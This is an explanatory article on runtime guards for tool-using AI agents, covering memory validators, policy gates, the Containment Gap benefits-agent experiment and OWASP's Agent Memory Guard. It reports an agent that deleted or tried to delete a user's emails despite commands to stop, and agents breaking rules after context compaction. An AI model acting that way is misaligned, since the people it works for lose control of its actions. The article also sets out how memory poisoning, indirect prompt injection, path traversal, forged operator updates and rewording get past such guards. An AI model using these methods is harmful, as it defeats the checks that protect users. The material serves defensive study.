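# Lightweight runtime guards for tool-using AI agents: memory integrity validators, policy gates and their overhead

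## Where a guard sits between a model, its memory and its tools

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can call tools and keep notes between steps or sessions. The tools are ordinary functions, such as reading a file, searching a mailbox or sending a payment. The notes make up the agent's persistent memory, which it reads back in later steps. A runtime guard is conventional software that sits between the model and its memory or tools. It checks each memory operation or tool call while the agent runs, and can refuse one before it takes effect. A guard on memory is called a memory integrity validator, and a guard that tests tool calls against explicit rules is called a policy gate.

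Developers build guards because a model receives everything as text, and text has no formal marker that separates instructions from data (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *AgentDojo*). An email that the agent opens only to summarise can therefore change what the agent does next.

### One turn of the loop

An assistant that handles a small firm's post and invoices, for example, works in a loop. The harness, which is the program around the model, gathers the user's request, the developer's standing instructions and any recalled notes into the context, the text the model works from. The model plans a step and outputs a tool call, a structured request such as "read the newest email". The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the context. The model can then call another tool, answer the user or save a note, and the loop starts again.

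Now suppose, in one email, an attacker claims that a regular supplier has moved to a new bank account and asks the assistant to update its records. The model summarises the email for the user and saves a note with the new account number. Three weeks later, the user asks the assistant to pay that supplier's invoice. The harness retrieves the note, the model fills in the account number, and the money goes to the attacker. Software could have intervened at four points in this sequence.

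| Point | What passes through it | What a guard could check |
|---|---|---|
| Tool result | The text of the email | Wording that looks like an instruction |
| Memory write | The note with the new account | Whether an email may set payment details |
| Memory read | The same note, three weeks later | Where the note came from, and whether it has changed |
| Tool call | The payment request | The account number against the supplier register |

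The story contains three attacks that are often given the same name. Indirect prompt injection happens when the model reads the email and follows an instruction that did not come from the user. Memory poisoning is the false note, which keeps influencing the model after the email has left the context. Tool misuse is the payment, where the model calls a legitimate tool with an argument the attacker chose. These attacks can occur separately. For example, an email that triggers a payment immediately doesn't need to poison memory.

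Memory poisoning is the hardest of these attacks to notice. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, observes that the attack looks like a normal write in one session and a normal read in another, and no single session holds evidence of both. An email that poisons memory need not contain an instruction, since a statement that an account has changed might be enough. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, tested four prompt-injection defences against poisoning attempts. The strongest, PromptArmor, caught 84% of the attempts with visible patterns such as explicit commands, but only 42.5% of those that read like ordinary facts or past experience.

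Dash and colleagues list four ways that content enters an agent's memory: an explicit instruction to save something, a standing policy to save whatever seems useful, the summary a harness writes when the context fills up, and the write-up of a finished task as a reusable procedure. They found that agents typically run no check between deciding to write something and storing it. A validator attached only to an explicit "save" tool would miss the summaries. Agents also differ in how they read memory. OpenClaw retrieves notes when the model calls a search tool, while Hermes loads its memory into the standing instructions at the start of every session, so a guard on a search tool would not intercept Hermes's memory reads.

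### The reference monitor

In computer security, this kind of checkpoint is called a reference monitor. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed it in a report to the US Air Force on how people with different clearances could safely share one machine. A reference monitor compares every program's request for data, devices or other programs with a list of what the program's user may do. The programs it checks must not be able to tamper with it, the system must invoke it every time, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

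Anderson's example of failure was a Honeywell operating system, GCOS III. Most of it ran in a mode that switched off the memory checks, which broke the second requirement. It was also 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, which broke the third.

Some agent guards are explicitly designed to meet the same standard. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes ARM, a guard that runs as a separate process and forms the only route between the model and its tool server. Its rules are in four layers, and any layer can deny a call. But the guard's own code can't ensure that it is the only route, because that depends on how the system is installed.

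*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's action can reach the outside world and works out which of them a guard can check from each position. A basic gateway in front of remote tool servers covers one path, and the harness's own permission system covers five. Five paths, including background processes that outlive the tool call that started them, are out of reach of any guard above the operating system's kernel. A guard in the kernel could in principle cover 13, but it works with file paths and network addresses and has no record of which tool the model called.

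Their experiments tested only four of the 15 paths, so much of that map rests on analysis. With harness permissions and a gateway both on, eight of 15 test actions took effect without any policy check. The kernel guard they tried also missed eight, including all seven tool calls. These gaps may not matter much for the invoice assistant, since its only way to move money is a payment tool, and a gate on that tool checks every payment. They matter more for a coding agent, because a command line gives it more ways to act.

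Even a perfectly placed monitor only applies the rules it has. *Agenra* (2026) describes a compromised directory that returns a wrong address even though the monitor follows its lookup rule correctly.

### Least privilege and deny-by-default

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives two further principles for writing the rules. One is least privilege, which means that every program and user should work with the smallest set of permissions the job requires. An agent that only summarises email should have no payment tool, so that no email can make it pay anyone.

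Deny-by-default means that the guard refuses whatever the rules do not expressly permit, usually by means of an allowlist. Saltzer and Schroeder argue for it because a forgotten allowlist entry makes a legitimate request fail and somebody complains, while a forgotten entry on a list of forbidden things lets a bad request through, perhaps without anyone noticing.

An article from the technical publisher O'Reilly describes such a gate for a purchasing agent. The agent may approve invoices up to $50,000, only for vendors in an approved registry, and needs human approval above $10,000. The gate immediately rejects a request to approve $1.2 million, whatever text led the model to make it. But these three rules would let through the poisoned payment in the earlier example if the invoice were small, because the amount is normal and the supplier is genuine. Only a rule that compares the account number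 with the firm's records would stop it.

Allowlists can also become outdated. O'Reilly describes a 2025 attack on Salesforce's Agentforce in which customer data could be sent to a domain that was still on the trusted list after its registration had lapsed. The researchers had bought the domain for about five dollars.

### Why a rule in the prompt is not enough

Writing "never pay a new account without asking" into the agent's instructions would take less work than adding a guard, but the agent can lose that rule because its context has a size limit. As the context fills, harnesses compact it by replacing older turns with a short summary or dropping them. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested what this does to rules. Each test session stated a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, then added a long stretch of routine work, then asked for something the rule forbade. A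 program scored the resulting tool call.

While the rule was in view, none of the seven models broke it. After a single compaction, they broke it in 30% of sessions overall, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. Chen then tested existing agent software. In LangGraph, a framework for building agents, with a step that summarises memory, violations by DeepSeek-V4 rose from 0% to 65% (13 of 20 runs). With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 40% to 85%, but the rise itself is hardly in doubt.

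The violations fairly clearly came from summaries dropping the rule, since they reached 38% when that happened and stayed at 0% when the summary kept it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of sessions when working from its own summaries and in 53% when working from DeepSeek's. The losses were mainly of house rules, such as spending limits, which a model has no other reason to follow. Prohibitions that training already instils, such as those on disclosing personal data, mostly survived.

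Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, told an OpenClaw agent to suggest emails for deletion and wait for approval. In a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Yue wrote that the size of the real inbox triggered compaction and that the agent lost the instruction. Accounts of the damage vary. Fortune (2026) quoted a conference speaker who said the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records an attempt to delete emails despite repeated commands to stop.

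Chen found no decay, however, when the rule sat in a system message that the harness preserves through compaction. Copying the rule back in after each compaction also brought violations to 0%, adding about 47 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). With the rule restored this way, violations still rose to 17% when a message in the recent context posed as an update from the operator. Adding a note that conversation could not override the rule lowered the figure only to 10%. When authority depends on text in the context, an attacker can write text that claims it. A policy gate avoids both decay and forged updates if it keeps its rules in a file outside the context and accepts changes only through a channel the model cannot reach.

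### Fixed rules and second opinions

A guard can decide by fixed code or by asking another model. Fixed code is quick and easy to audit, and it always gives the same answer to the same request under the same rules and records. But it needs structured input. A payment call with a named payee and an amount is easy to check, while a shell command is harder because it may do almost anything. *Tether* (2026) deals with this by tracing the system calls a command makes in an isolated layer and translating them into plain actions, such as "read" or "copy", that rules can apply to.

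According to *Tether*, many production harnesses have a second model review each command. The reviewer can judge cases that no rule covers, but it adds delay and uses more tokens. O'Reilly also objects that hostile text may fool the reviewer as well as the first model. *AgentBouncer* (2026) combines model review with a preset profile. The profile handles familiar requests, a model decides the rest, and the guard stores each decision for the remainder of the run. An approval can also cover everything under a parent resource, such as a folder. Reusing decisions saves model calls, but Saltzer and Schroeder advised scepticism about remembered permissions because the circumstances behind them can change.

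Both methods face a problem described in *Kairos* (2026). Whether an action is legitimate often depends on the user's intent, and no guard has full information about that. A guard that can only allow or block must therefore err towards blocking legitimate actions or allowing attacks. *Kairos* adds the option of holding an action's effect in a staging area and deciding later.

Memory guards often also use a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes deterministically from a piece of data. Any change to the data almost certainly changes the fingerprint. A keyed hash mixes a secret key into the computation, so that someone without the key cannot produce a valid fingerprint for an altered record. A validator can fingerprint each note when the agent saves it and check the fingerprint when the agent reads it back, which exposes tampering in between. This check would not catch the supplier's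 false account number, which was already false when the agent saved it and would therefore have a valid fingerprint.

### How to measure a guard

AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al.) is a benchmark that pairs ordinary office tasks with an attacker's goals. Its four simulated settings are a workspace with email and calendar, a Slack chat, a travel agency and a bank. The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 pairings of a task with an attack. Programs score the outcome by inspecting the final state of the simulated accounts, because an injected instruction could also mislead a model acting as judge. *SecOPD* (2026) reports 949 pairings for version 1.2.1. Only the workspace setting grew, from 240 pairings to 560, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

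The main security measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking. A guard that refused everything would reduce both to zero. False blocks, the legitimate writes, memories or tool calls that a guard refuses, need to be counted separately because an agent may fail a task for unrelated reasons or complete it despite a false block.

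Memory attacks need to be measured at two steps, and Dash and colleagues measured both: how often a false record got into memory, and how often a stored record changed behaviour in a later session. These rates averaged 67% and 65% for Hermes, and 34% and 17% for OpenClaw. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives end-to-end success of about 43% for Hermes and 5% for OpenClaw. All the tests used one model, GPT-OSS-120B.

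Delay is usually reported as the p50 latency, which half of all calls stay within, and the p99 latency, which 99% stay within. Although only 1% of calls exceed the p99 latency, an agent that makes 100 guarded calls in a task has a 63% chance of at least one such delay, if slow calls occur independently. Likewise, a guard that wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate calls has a 63% chance of blocking at least one in 100, if its errors are independent.

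The most important thing to know about an attack success rate is whether the attacks were fixed, meaning replayed from a set list, or adaptive, meaning adjusted to the defence. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces an automatic attacker whose only feedback is whether each attempt succeeded. With an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, the PIGuard detector stopped every fixed attack, but adaptive attacks succeeded 28% of the time. Progent, a policy gate with rules on tool names and arguments, remained effective in the same comparison.

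Undefended models show a similar gap. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) worked with British testers on attacks tailored to a 2024 model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that success rose from 11% with the best standard attack to 81% with the best new one. Across five attack goals, making 25 attempts at each instead of one raised average success from 57% to 80%. A later public contest drew more than 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports at least one successful attack on every model.

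## The Containment Gap experiment: two small guards on a benefits agent

*The Containment Gap* (Hossain, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) adds two short runtime guards to a simulated agent that approves or denies welfare claims. The memory integrity validator is 16 lines of pseudocode and the policy gate is 19, and neither calls a model. In the main experiments, every attack succeeded without the guards and none succeeded with them. Each check took less than 0.2 milliseconds. However, the attacks were all fixed in advance, and some of the percentages come from only five or six decisions.

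Developers usually build agents on a framework, a ready-made library that supplies the loop, the tool connections and often some form of memory. "The Containment Gap" argues that the same attacks keep working on different agents because frameworks let data pass from one stage to the next unchecked. It includes an audit of three popular frameworks to see whether any of them checked data between stages by default.

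### A formal model of containment

Hossain and colleagues describe an agent as four functions in a loop. Perception, P, processes input from outside. Reasoning, B, plans an action from that input and the current memory. Execution, E, runs the tool. An update function, U, then writes the outcome back to memory. At step t, with input oₜ and memory mₜ, the agent's action is

Φ(oₜ, mₜ) = E(B(P(oₜ), mₜ)).

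Let A be the set of all actions the agent could take, and C the smaller set that policy permits. The agent has "execution containment" if Φ(oₜ, mₜ) is in C at every step. If E runs whatever B proposes, nothing ensures this. "The Containment Gap" compares that arrangement to running a user's program with full kernel privileges.

In this notation, a policy gate is a function π between B and E that lets a planned action through only if the result lies in C. When a memory validator rejects a write, memory stays as it was (mₜ₊₁ = mₜ). The formula makes it fairly clear why The Containment Gap uses both, since a gate alone can let a false record enter m, where B will read it at every later step, and a validator alone can let the agent take a harmful action immediately.

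### Six principles, three frameworks

"The Containment Gap" expands this model into six principles and scores LangChain, AutoGPT and the OpenAI Agents SDK (software development kit) against each. A framework met a principle only if the protection worked without configuration. "Opt-in" below means a developer has to switch the protection on or set it up.

| Principle | What it requires | LangChain | AutoGPT | OpenAI Agents SDK |
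|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning-execution separation | A policy gate between the plan and the tool | Opt-in | Absent | Opt-in |
| Capability scoping | Session limits on tools, parameters, call rates and duration | Opt-in | Absent | Opt-in |
| Memory integrity | A test on every write to long-term memory | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Layer-transition validation | Checks between all stages, as well as on the first input | Opt-in | Absent | Opt-in |
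| Authenticated communication | Verifiable credentials on messages between agents | Absent | Absent | Opt-in |
| Runtime monitoring | An anomaly detector that can trigger containment | Opt-in | Opt-in | Opt-in |

Two raters scored all 18 combinations, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). A third rater helped settle disagreements.

The audit's main result is that no framework met any principle by default. This is a strict test, because in ten of the 18 cases the framework offered a mechanism that a developer could turn on. The scoring was generous in another respect, because the raters recorded only whether a mechanism existed, not how well it worked. LangChain's tracing service, for example, counts as opt-in monitoring although it detects no anomalies. The Containment Gap also observes that AutoGPT, the most autonomous of the three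 frameworks, has the fewest protections, and concludes that AutoGPT's designers traded safety for autonomy. Three frameworks are too few to support a general pattern.

Memory integrity was the only principle for which all three frameworks had nothing. The raters marked OpenAI down because its kit had no native memory layer, but that reason is now out of date. OpenAI's *Sessions* guide describes built-in session memory that stores every new message and tool call once a developer enables it. OpenAI then added "configurable memory" in April 2026, two months before the paper appeared, according to its *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026). The low score probably still stands. In OpenAI's *Agent memory* guide, a model condenses past conversations into files for later runs, and agents are instructed to treat those files as guidance only, but the guide describes no check on what goes into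 them.

LangChain might now earn a better score, because its Deep Agents package appears to offer opt-in protection under the paper's rubric. According to the package's *Memory* page, a malicious user could inject instructions into memory that other users share. By default the agent can still read and write its memory files, but a developer can make files read-only, require human approval for sensitive writes, or add a "policy hook" that runs custom validation.

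Checks on tool calls also remain opt-in. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, tool guardrails run only on the function tools a developer attaches them to.

### The benefits agent and the false note

Hossain and colleagues used LangChain to build a conversational agent that reads a benefits claim and approves or denies it. Under a fixed rule, the agent should approve a claim only if income is below $40,000 and the household has more than two people. They generated 250 claims, 50 from each of five regions, and ran 40 of them in each test. Their main model was Qwen-2.5 3B-Instruct, which is small enough to run locally. They ran the memory tests with three random seeds.

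With no attack, the agent decided 100%, 75% and 97.5% of the claims correctly, for a mean accuracy of 0.908. Mean accuracy fell to 0.558 when a false note was added to the agent's memory at claim 11, disguised as a policy to deny Region B applicants with incomes below $30,000. "The Containment Gap" defines the corruption rate as the share of targeted decisions after the note that differ from those made with no attack. This rate was 1.000 with every seed. The rate of wrongful denials in Region B reached 0.889. It is lower than the corruption rate, probably because it includes claims that the agent decided before the note was added.

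"The Containment Gap" put the note into memory as part of the experiment, so unlike the study by Dash and colleagues, it measured only the effect of a stored record. A corruption rate of 1.000 therefore does not measure how likely an outside attacker is to succeed.

The agent's memory was also very simple. It used LangChain's ConversationBufferMemory class, which stores the entire conversation history without further processing, according to LangChain's *buffer* reference page. The false note therefore stayed in the history the model used for later claims.

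### How the validator decides

The validator intercepts the call that saves an exchange to memory. It receives the input, the agent's output and a source label, which can be "agent", "external" or "unknown". The 16 lines come down to four steps:

1. If the label is "external", join the input and output and compare the text with a list of policy-override patterns. Reject the write if any pattern matches.
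2. If the label is "external" and the input is not valid JSON, a standard format for structured data, reject the write.
3. Whatever the label, compare the joined text with a list of demographic-denial patterns. Reject the write if any pattern matches.
4. Otherwise, accept the write.

Each rejection carries the name of the rule behind it. The patterns are regular expressions, which are formulas for finding particular sequences of characters.

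If the false note is labeled "external", the first step should catch it, because it is presented as a policy change. If its wording matches none of the override patterns, the second step still rejects it, because an ordinary English sentence is not valid JSON. If the same note were labeled "agent", it would skip both steps and be checked only against the demographic patterns. Those would probably catch it too, since it is an instruction to deny people from a named region.

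In the experiment, the validator did reject the note. Corruption fell to zero with all three seeds, and mean accuracy recovered to 0.967. The paper does not report which rule caught the note.

This isn't a strong test, because *The Containment Gap* tests its own patterns for demographic targeting and policy overrides on a note that contains both. The paper acknowledges that the patterns are fragile against rewording. LangChain's *Guardrails* page also warns that rule-based checks in general "may miss nuanced violations". Despite its name, the "schema_nonconformant" rule checks only that the input is valid JSON, not that it has the expected fields, so false information in the right format can pass.

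The treatment of labels is a more basic weakness. A write labeled "unknown" skips the same two steps as one from the agent, so the validator trusts text of unknown origin as much as the agent's own. The validator also accepts whatever its patterns do not forbid, although Hossain and colleagues recommend rejecting untrusted memory writes by default.

Even a correct label can mislead, because much of what an agent saves is its own rewording of something it has read. When the invoice assistant summarises a hostile email and saves the summary, the label "agent" is accurate, but the attacker supplied the content. The validator would check that note only for demographic denials, so it would miss a false bank account number. Guards such as MemLineage address this by tracking what each memory derives from.

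### How the policy gate decides

The policy gate checks each tool call just before it runs. Its inputs are the tool's name and arguments, an allowlist of tools, the permitted areas for reading and writing files, and a count of calls. It works as follows:

1. If the count is over the limit, block the call.
2. If the tool's name is not on the allowlist, block the call.
3. If the tool reads a file, work out the file's true location. Block the call if that location is outside the reading area.
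4. If the tool writes a file, do the same with the writing area.
5. Otherwise, allow the call.

The third and fourth steps guard against path traversal, an attack in which a file path begins in a permitted folder but includes instructions to go up a folder, so that it ends somewhere else. For example, hostile text might lead the benefits agent to request a file by a path that starts in its claims folder but ends among the system's settings. If the agent is under its call limit, the first two steps would let the call through, since the file-reading tool is on the allowlist. Checking only the start of the path would also miss the attack, so the gate resolves the whole path, finds that it leads outside the reading area and blocks the call before the tool opens anything.

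The Containment Gap tested the gate on 100 hostile prompts: 50 path traversals, 25 calls to unauthorised outside services and 25 writes to protected files. All 100 succeeded without the gate and none succeeded with it. Each attack needed a tool or location that the rules excluded, and the gate compares exact names and resolved locations, so the perfect score mainly confirms that the code works as written. The gate still protects better than the validator's patterns, because an attacker can't get past it by rewording the hostile text.

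The gate cannot stop the agent from calling a permitted tool with a harmful argument, unless the tool reads or writes files. If a developer added a payment tool to the allowlist, the gate would let the agent pay anyone any amount. The gate also would not prevent the wrongful denials in the memory experiment, because denying a claim is a normal action for this agent.

The eligibility rule fits in a single line of code, so a more specific gate could apply it to each claim and block any denial that contradicts the result, whatever the agent's memory contained. Real benefits decisions may involve judgements that are harder to put into code.

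### Larger models

The Containment Gap repeated the tests on two commercial models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, with one seed and 40 claims per test. Both models decided every claim correctly when memory was clean. After the false note, both had a corruption rate of 1.000 and an accuracy of 0.875. The validator restored perfect accuracy, and the gate again blocked every tool attack. Safety training apparently gave the larger models no protection here. This is not very surprising, because a false policy note contains no request that looks harmful in itself, and the model has no independent record of the real policy to compare it with.

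An accuracy of 0.875 means five wrong decisions out of 40. Since both models had previously made no errors, the corruption rate of 1.000 is based on at most five decisions for each model. At the usual 95% confidence level, five out of five is compatible with a true rate as low as about 50%. The note clearly changes decisions, but these runs can't show that it always does.

The counts also suggest that the attack disrupted Qwen's decisions beyond the targeted group. With the seed used for the commercial models, Qwen went from no errors to 14, while each commercial model made five. If all three models saw the same 40 claims, at least nine of Qwen's errors fell outside the targeted group.

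Testing the validator with more models adds almost no evidence, because the model takes no part in the check. The three Qwen runs and the two commercial runs therefore amount to roughly one test of the validator's patterns. The paper's dataset also contains 100 memory-poisoning payloads. The share of those that the validator rejected would be much more informative, but the paper does not report it.

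### Harm that overall accuracy hides

A second experiment used a stricter rule with five conditions: an income below $38,000, a household of at least three, a dependant under 18, no benefits in the previous 12 months and at least 24 months of residency. It used another 250 generated claims and ran 80 per test on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o-mini, again with a single seed.

| Model | Measure | Clean | Poisoned | Poisoned, with validator |
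|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Accuracy | 1.000 | 0.925 | 1.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Region B wrongful denials | 0.000 | 0.750 | 0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Corruption rate | – | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Accuracy | 0.925 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Region B wrongful denials | 0.250 | 0.875 | 0.250 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Corruption rate | – | 1.000 | 0.167 |

The paper bases its most worrying claim on the GPT-4o-mini results, in which wrongful denials in Region B rose 3.5-fold but overall accuracy fell by only 2.5 percentage points. Someone monitoring only accuracy could easily have mistaken that drop for noise.

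Overall accuracy can hide this kind of harm when the targeted group is small. An attack that affects 10% of claims can lower accuracy by at most ten percentage points, even if it reverses every decision in that group. The reported rates are consistent with a sample in which eight of 80 claims, or 10%, were eligible claims from Region B.

Chance also seems to have hidden some of the harm. GPT-4o-mini made six errors in the clean run and eight after the false note. If there were eight eligible Region B claims, wrongful denials among them rose from two to seven, so errors on all other claims must have fallen from four to one. If those other errors had stayed at four, the model's accuracy would have dropped to about 0.86. An attentive operator might well have noticed Sonnet's accuracy fall from 1.000 to 0.925.

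The abstract of *The Containment Gap* on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, describes the corruption as "invisible to standard monitoring". The version posted in June describes it as "difficult to detect", which fits the evidence better. An agency using the agent on real claims usually wouldn't know the correct answer to every claim, so it would probably monitor approval rates. Breaking those down by region would expose an attack this severe.

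The Containment Gap estimates that an agency with 50,000 applications a month, a fifth of which meet the attacker's criteria, would wrongly deny about 8,900 people a month. This is the 10,000 targeted applications multiplied by 0.889, the small Qwen model's wrongful denial rate under the simpler rule. The estimate illustrates scale and is not a forecast.

With the validator on, GPT-4o-mini still had a corruption rate of 0.167, which is what one corrupted decision out of six would give. The rate counts any decision that flips from the clean run, whatever the cause, and GPT-4o-mini makes mistakes even without an attack. It wrongly denied a quarter of eligible Region B applicants in the clean run and the same share with the validator on. The most likely explanation is that it denied a different applicant the second time, rather than that an attack got past the validator.

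### What the theorem assumes

Hossain and colleagues also offer a theorem that no single-step memory-poisoning attack can cause a persistent policy violation in an agent with both guards, policy-gated execution and validated memory writes. In their proof sketch, the validator rejects any hostile write, so memory does not change, and the gate keeps every action inside C, so no action breaks policy.

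The first part is an assumption, because the theorem defines its validator as one that rejects every hostile write. A list of regular expressions rejects only text that matches one of its patterns. The theorem therefore comes close to stating that false memories do no harm if they are never stored. The Containment Gap cites its zero corruption rates as confirmation, but rejecting one note doesn't show that the validator would reject others.

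The theorem also depends on what C contains. In the experiment, the gate defines permitted actions by tool names, file locations and a call limit, so a wrongful denial falls inside C. The guarantee would cover the benefits attack only if the definition of C included the eligibility rule. The theorem does not cover multi-step attacks, and the paper acknowledges that neither guard handles a series of operations that are harmless individually but harmful together.

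A companion proposition, that neither guard is enough alone, is better supported because it follows from the structure of the loop. The experiments add little evidence for it, since they tested the validator against the false note and the gate against the tool attacks, but never combined the two kinds of attack.

### False blocks and overhead

The Containment Gap reports no false-block rate for either guard. Its accuracy figures don't show how often the validator blocks legitimate writes, because each claim contains all the facts that the rule needs, so the agent doesn't need to remember earlier claims. A validator that rejected every write would also keep out the false note, and would probably achieve much the same accuracy.

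The validator will probably block some legitimate entries. It rejects any outside input that isn't JSON, including a true note that a caseworker writes in ordinary prose. It also joins the agent's input and output before searching for demographic denials, so a record of a correct decision to deny someone in Region B could contain both a region and a denial, much like the false note. Whether the validator would reject that record depends on how narrow its patterns are.

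One result is at least consistent with this. With seed 7, Qwen's accuracy was 0.750 in the clean run but 0.925 with both the false note and the validator added. "The Containment Gap" attributes the low clean score to randomness in a small model, which may be right. But accuracy might also have risen because the validator discarded legitimate exchanges and left the model with less text to process. A count of rejected writes would settle the question. In live use, wrongly rejected writes could be hard to notice because the validator drops them silently.

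How often the gate wrongly blocks an action depends on how completely the developer lists the tools and folders the agent needs. "The Containment Gap" suggests that an allowlist suits agencies and healthcare providers with limited resources, but may not suit systems in which several agents work together and their needs change.

The speed results are easier to accept. With Qwen, the validator took a mean of 0.016 milliseconds per check and the gate 0.129. For an agent that made 100 memory writes and 100 tool calls, the checks would take about 15 milliseconds in total and use no tokens. With the commercial models, the mean was 0.006 to 0.008 milliseconds for the validator and 0.095 to 0.098 for the gate. The Containment Gap reports only mean delays, not how long the slowest checks took. It predicts that a validator able to judge meaning would resist rewording better, but would add the delay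 of a model call and could make mistakes.

The Containment Gap reports experiments only on LangChain and leaves AutoGPT, the OpenAI kit, adaptive attackers and real deployments to future work. Developers using the validator would have to adapt it, because LangChain has deprecated ConversationBufferMemory and tells developers not to use its underlying class in new code. One of LangChain's newer policy hooks would be a natural place to attach the validator.

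## OWASP Agent Memory Guard: scanning every memory read and write

Agent Memory Guard is a free Python library that checks every entry an agent saves to memory or reads back from it. In its published benchmark, a version that uses fixed rules caught 37 of 40 attack payloads, let all 15 harmless samples through and took a median of 59 microseconds. But the benchmark's four attack categories match four of the tool's own detectors, and none consists of false statements that read like ordinary facts.

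Vaishnavi Gudur created the library as a project of OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit known for its lists of common software security risks. OWASP released a list of ten risks for AI agents in December 2025, according to Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* (2025). The list's sixth entry, ASI06, is "Memory & Context Poisoning". A co-lead of that entry explains in OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) that the core issue is that an agent carries untrusted input forward instead of just processing it. Agent Memory Guard is the reference implementation for ASI06, a working example of a defence that developers can use or copy.

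### Detectors, policy and snapshots

The library treats memory as a set of entries, each stored under a name called a key, such as "session.notes". Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* describes five detectors:

1. Hash baselines cover entries that the developer marks as immutable, such as the user's ID. The guard stores a hash of each one, computed with the standard SHA-256 method, which exposes any change made directly in the database.
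2. The injection detector searches for phrases typical of prompt injection, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions.
3. The sensitive-data detector searches for passwords, access tokens and personal data.
4. The protected-key detector flags attempts to change entries that the developer has reserved, such as the agent's role.
5. The size detector flags entries above 64 kilobytes, or ten times larger than the previous value under the same key.

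The project's own documentation also lists a detector for entries that change unusually often.

Detectors only report what they find. A YAML policy file determines whether the guard allows the entry, redacts the offending part, quarantines the entry or blocks it. OWASP's example policy blocks injection phrases and changes to protected keys, redacts secrets and quarantines oversized entries. Its default action is "allow", so, like the Containment Gap validator, it accepts anything its rules don't forbid.

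One of OWASP's examples is an agent that tries to save a GitHub access token under the key "session.creds". With the example policy, the write goes through these steps:

1. The agent passes the key and the text to the guard's write function, which stands in front of the memory store.
2. The detectors examine both. The key is not protected, the text is short and it contains no injection phrase, but part of it matches the pattern for a GitHub token.
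3. The guard looks up the rule for sensitive data and finds the action "redact".
4. It removes the token and stores what remains.
5. It records the decision as a structured event that an operator can examine later.

If the text had been an order to ignore previous instructions, the action would have been "block", so the guard would have raised an error and left memory unchanged.

The invoice assistant's false note would probably have a better chance of getting past the guard. It gives a supplier's new account number in a short sentence with no injection phrase, and a general notes entry is not protected. The sensitive-data detector might redact the number, depending on its patterns, but it would also redact genuine ones. A developer could get much better protection by keeping account numbers under protected keys. The guard would then block the change however the attacker worded the email,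 but the firm would need a separate channel for real changes of bank.

The guard can also save copies of memory, called snapshots, and roll memory back to one. This helps only if somebody notices the poisoning and has a snapshot from before it happened. In the invoice example, a rollback would remove the false note along with every legitimate note saved in the three weeks before the payment, unless an operator restored the legitimate ones separately.

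### What 55 test cases can show

The guard caught 92.5% of the benchmark's attacks (its recall). Help Net Security reports that it caught every injection and protected-key payload, 83% of the sensitive-data payloads and 80% of the oversized ones. It missed three payloads in total, two of them in the sensitive-data category, so these percentages imply 12 sensitive-data payloads and five oversized ones. More than 40% of the attacks therefore tested for leaked secrets and oversized content rather than for false or hostile beliefs. The benchmark had no separate category for the hash baselines.

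Two of the misses were access tokens slightly longer than the detector's patterns allow. Its pattern for GitHub tokens requires exactly 36 characters after the prefix, and the payload had 37. A Google key had 38 characters where the pattern requires 35. Gudur chose fixed lengths to avoid flagging random strings, but such patterns stop working whenever a provider lengthens its tokens.

The third miss was a 58,913-byte block of structured data, just under the size limit. Help Net Security reports that the check for tenfold growth would catch it in production, but the benchmark started each case with an empty guard that had no earlier value to compare. In production, the check would catch the block only if the previous value under the same key was smaller than about 5,900 bytes, and a new key would have no previous value.

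The zero false-positive rate is weak evidence because it comes from only 15 harmless samples. If the guard wrongly flags a share p of legitimate entries, the chance that 15 independent samples all pass is (1 − p)¹⁵. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 0.18.

So at 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as about 18%. At that rate, an agent that saves 50 legitimate notes a day would have about nine of them blocked, redacted or quarantined. The true rate may well be much lower, since the token patterns are so narrow. But bringing the upper limit below 1% would take 299 harmless samples without an error, all resembling what agents really save. For example, a security team's notes that quote a hostile email could easily trigger the injection detector.

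The reported precision of 100%, meaning that every alert was a real attack, also depends on the share of attacks in the benchmark, which was 73%. If only one write in 1,000 were an attack and the guard wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate writes, only about one alert in 12 would be a real attack, assuming the same recall.

The speed figure is less worrying. At 59 microseconds each, 100 checks would take about six milliseconds and use no tokens. The Containment Gap validator is faster, but both take negligible time compared with a model's response. The published figure is a median, so it doesn't show how long the slowest checks take.

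### Rules an attacker can read

The code is open source, so an attacker can study the detectors and default rules before writing a payload. Gudur told Help Net Security that this matters much more for some checks than for others.

Protected-key checks test an entry's destination rather than its wording, so even an attacker who knows the rule can't evade it by rephrasing. Hash baselines are similarly hard to evade, but because SHA-256 uses no secret key, an attacker who can change both an entry and its baseline could replace them with a matching pair.

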